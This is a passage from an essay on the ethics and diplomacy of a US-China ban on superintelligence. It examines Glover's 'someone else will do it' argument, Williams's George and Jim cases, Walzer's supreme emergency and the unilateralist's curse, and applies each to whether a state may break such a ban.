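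Friedman's main criticism is that a shared fear does not produce a deal. Access to research might persuade China to sign, but it would make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a large American lead would look to China like containment. Courts, Congress and companies would also limit what an American president could promise. Inspectors could check whether a country was keeping its promises, but could not give it a reason to keep doing so as the balance of power changed. According to Friedman, the project also acknowledges in its own assessment that important parts of the monitoring system do not exist yet.

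In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Soares says *Plan A* would probably fail because people and AI systems working together on alignment would reach the wrong answers. He hopes the attempt might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade leaders to shut down development entirely. *Plan A* is sympathetic to a full shutdown but says it would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, leading to another dangerous race.

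Friedman would start with narrower measures, such as advance notice of certain activities, limited access to declared civilian data centres, joint tests for specific dangers, and concessions that either side could reverse. These would give officials some practice at resolving suspicions while the stakes were still low, and a record of past false alarms to consult before acting on a new suspicion. They would not prevent a determined government from building superintelligence.

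## Whether "someone worse will do it" is a good moral reason

A government that broke a ban on superintelligence and lost the legal argument could still say that it had done the right thing. It would say that a more dangerous project was coming anyway, so it was better for a careful country to get there first. People defend arms sales and weapons research similarly, and philosophers have argued about the excuse since the 1970s.

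China could make the defensive argument too, so an American who finds a reason persuasive can ask whether it would still seem acceptable if Chinese leaders gave it about America. A reason that fails this reversal test may just be a preference for one's own side.

### "If I don't, somebody else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks his country should not do this research, but says, truthfully, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover saw that the excuse could be used to defend almost anything, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

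Glover still found the argument hard to refute. He was defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. He thought the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", was a poor guide, because a country that disarmed alone on that reasoning might be destroyed. He advised checking whether the choice really makes no difference. A scientist who refuses on principle may make weapons research less respectable among his colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. His choice may also contribute to what Glover called a spiral, in which the number of people doing something influences others, as when falling confidence in a currency drives away more buyers.

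Glover admitted that an obscure scientist may have little influence of this kind, while someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might have a lot. In AI, the United States is in Russell's position, since Chinese leaders may decide to build superintelligence partly because America is building it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar argument about an imagined race to create digital copies of human brains. If every company mistreats its copies because competitors would, the companies together create the competition they cite as an excuse. The paper argues that the leading company has a special duty not to contribute to such a race.

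A country might say instead that its programme adds only a little to a race already under way. Glover answered this kind of excuse with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every one of the hundred bowls. Each believes he has done no noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the damage. By the same reasoning, a country that slightly speeds up a dangerous race is responsible for its share of the added danger.

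Glover thought the scientist should take the job when such effects are too small to matter. He added on the last page that people who accept the argument should sometimes keep quiet about it. A government could hardly do that when its rival was making the same calculation.

### George and Jim

Bernard Williams described two similar cases in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. In one, George is an unemployed chemist with a young family. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The case for taking the job closely resembles the defensive argument, because if George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with greater zeal.

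Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let the others go free if Jim kills one villager himself. If he refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

Under utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total happiness, George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought this was wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but he objected to the reasoning in both cases. Utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, and Williams thought this left out the other person's intentions. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Likewise, an American decision to hold back would not force China to build superintelligence.

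Glover replied that when people refuse in order to keep their hands clean, others usually suffer for it. He named this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who had said that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. The reply is especially strong when applied to a president, whose job is to protect other people. If a Chinese project would certainly kill millions and an American one would certainly prevent this, a president could not justify refusing to build the American one merely to keep a clear conscience.

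A government deciding whether to race knows much less than Jim. Jim can see the guns, he did nothing to cause the massacre, and the captain has offered to call it off. The villager he shoots would have died anyway. The American government would be guessing at Chinese plans that its own programme might have influenced. It would also endanger billions of people who never asked for its help and might have been safe if both countries had held back.

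George's situation is closer, but there is only one job, so by taking it he keeps the zealot out of the laboratory. Starting an American superintelligence project would not stop Chinese engineers from working on theirs, so the world would have two projects instead of one. The American project would replace the Chinese one only if America built superintelligence first and then stopped China.

Jim's reason for shooting passes the reversal test, because anyone who thinks he should shoot would presumably say the same of a traveller from an enemy country. The reason for racing does less well on this test. Suppose two chemists would both prefer that nobody did the research, but each takes a post only because the other is about to take one. Each can truthfully say that the other was going ahead, even though neither would have done so alone.

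### Supreme emergency

Another moral defence is that extreme danger permits an act that is normally forbidden. The American philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known version in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He held that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in what he called a supreme emergency. The danger, such as a large-scale massacre, must be imminent and far worse than ordinary defeat. *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) explains that Walzer does not count the fear of a future danger, and that he allows the exception only if there is no other way to fight and win.

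Walzer's example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He defended the early raids, which began in 1940 when Britain seemed to stand alone against the Nazis, but not those carried out from 1942 to 1945, after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war. Walzer thought even the raids he defended were wrong, and that Britain was right not to honour Arthur Harris, who commanded the bombers. By this standard, a government that broke a ban in an emergency would have to admit it had done wrong. It would also have to stop once the emergency was over, as under the legal plea of necessity.

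Almost any danger that people warn of from a rival's superintelligence would be grave enough for Walzer, so in practice only the requirement of imminence would limit the exception. A Chinese project years from completion would not meet it. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", Walzer added that the emergency measure must not bring about an even worse disaster, and gave the destruction of humanity as his example. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Walzer's limit would count heavily against taking that risk to avoid Chinese rule. Officials who feared that a Chinese accident would destroy humanity could reply that a smaller risk of the same disaster was an improvement. They would have to show that racing lowered the total risk.

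Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* allows a state to strike first before an attack is imminent if its enemy shows a manifest intent to injure and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly magnify the risk. This test suits advocates of racing better than one that requires imminence. But the public record shows no Chinese plan to injure anyone with superintelligence, and an accident would involve no intent to injure. Walzer's test also concerns force against the threatening state, whereas an American superintelligence would put every country at risk.

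Writing about the invasion of Iraq in a 2006 preface, Walzer argued that governments should go to war over the evil a regime is doing, not over what it might be capable of. He thought the best argument for the war depended on optimism about how much harm it would do, and he denied that leaders are "morally allowed" such optimism when they impose the risks on other people. An advocate who assumes that American engineers will keep control of a superintelligence is optimistic in the same way. Walzer would have continued the embargo, inspections and no-fly zones, which he believed a reasonable fear could justify. The nearest equivalents for AI are chip controls and inspections of data centres.

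Critics think Walzer's exception is so broad that it defeats the rule. Bellamy writes that every nation at war believes it faces a supreme danger, and that even Walzer's example fails because Britain had help from Australia, Canada and India in 1940 and could have attacked military targets instead of cities. Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, every situation that justifies war must be one. A thesis, *Contemporary Terrorist Organizations and the Threat to Michael Walzer's Defense* (2009), finds the exception broad enough for terrorists to claim. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer because his conditions are strict. The conditions are strict as written, but the government that wants to use the exception usually decides whether they apply.

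Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether an enemy could also claim a supreme emergency. Chinese leaders certainly could, because they have heard Americans hope for military superiority and an "eternal 1991", and could say that the survival of their political system was at stake. Americans who would not accept this as a reason for China to break a ban need to explain why their own fear should count for more.

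### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every government were honest and cared only about humanity, letting each one decide for itself whether to build superintelligence would still lead to too much building. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) trace this problem to honest mistakes. Each member of a group estimates how much good a step would do, some estimates are too high, and any one member can take the step alone.

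Suppose that building superintelligence would be a mistake, and that each of *n* states has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that at least one builds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With five states and a 10 per cent chance of error each, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten states it is about 65 per cent. Governments that read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower these figures. If all the states always erred together, the chance would be 10 per cent.

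Selfish motives would raise the figures. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who concluded, after speaking privately to President Biden's senior officials, that "every move, every risk" was meant to keep China from winning.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which states would make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence before deciding, or demand a wider margin before acting. In one of the paper's examples, each member of a group of four should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in its estimate. States could also defer to a law or a majority vote while continuing to argue against it. If the five states voted, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of wrongly building would fall from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent. Complying with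 a treaty ban is a form of deference, and a state that breaks the ban because of its own secret assessment removes this protection for everyone.

The result also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act could favour enthusiasts, because a state that thought the idea was bad might never have acquired the means to act. A wider vote would include countries that cannot build superintelligence but would suffer if it went wrong.

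Deferring to others' judgment can prevent useful acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually helps. A ban on superintelligence might well need someone like Ellsberg to expose a covert project, but a mistaken leak would normally do far less damage than a mistaken decision to build superintelligence.

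The more serious objection is that deference fails if others are already acting. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. The paper discusses whether the fifth should have a vote, but not what the others should do once it starts. If the fifth nation were building superintelligence, the others could no longer prevent superintelligence just by not building it themselves.

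This is a good reason to reconsider once the fifth state's project is established. More often the other states would only suspect it, and the curse applies to suspicions too. If five states are all complying and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that another is cheating, the chance that at least one does so is again 41 per cent. If that state then starts building, the others have a real cheat to respond to. The parties could agree in advance to treat a state as a cheat only when most of them, or an independent inspectorate, accept the evidence. This would be slower than acting alone, so it would work only if inspectors could reach a finding before a covert project finished.

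### Whether the two sides are alike

The reversal test allows for differences between America and China. People let surgeons operate but not amateurs, and an amateur who trained as a surgeon could operate too. A government can likewise claim a special right to build superintelligence if it names a relevant difference and accepts that its rival would have the same right if it met the same standard.

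The strongest claim of this kind is about accountability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the investor Marc Andreessen's firm as saying that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". American courts, elections and newspapers restrain a president more than anything restrains the Communist Party. Walzer observes that genuine democracies have not mass-murdered their own citizens. The leading American AI companies also have better safety records than Chinese ones and let outsiders publish criticism of them. If one of the two countries had to control a superintelligence, these would be good reasons to prefer America.

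To justify racing, an advocate would need evidence that this accountability extends to the project itself. Voters cannot punish what they do not know about, and nobody had briefed President Clinton on the secret biological projects of the 1990s. A superintelligence programme under military secrecy would lose much of the accountability that makes America different. American accountability also largely stops at the border, and Walzer calls the record of democracies abroad "less satisfactory". On safety, the most useful evidence would be that American developers stop when their precautions are inadequate, even when a competitor is close behind.

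Chinese officials could list their own reasons to distrust the United States. Xi has asked for tighter control of AI than Trump has, and only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war. Chinese officials have reason to doubt American promises, much as Americans have reason to doubt that Xi would accept real limits on his own power.

A government could show that its safety claim was sincere by announcing a standard in advance and letting independent inspectors apply it. Suppose Washington said that a country could build superintelligence only if the inspectors found its project safe enough, and safer than any rival's. If a Chinese project met the standard and Washington still refused to stand aside, its real objection would be to Chinese power. That might be a good objection, but better safety engineering would not answer it. Washington would have to persuade other countries that they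 would be safer under American power, and explain what they could do if that turned out to be wrong.
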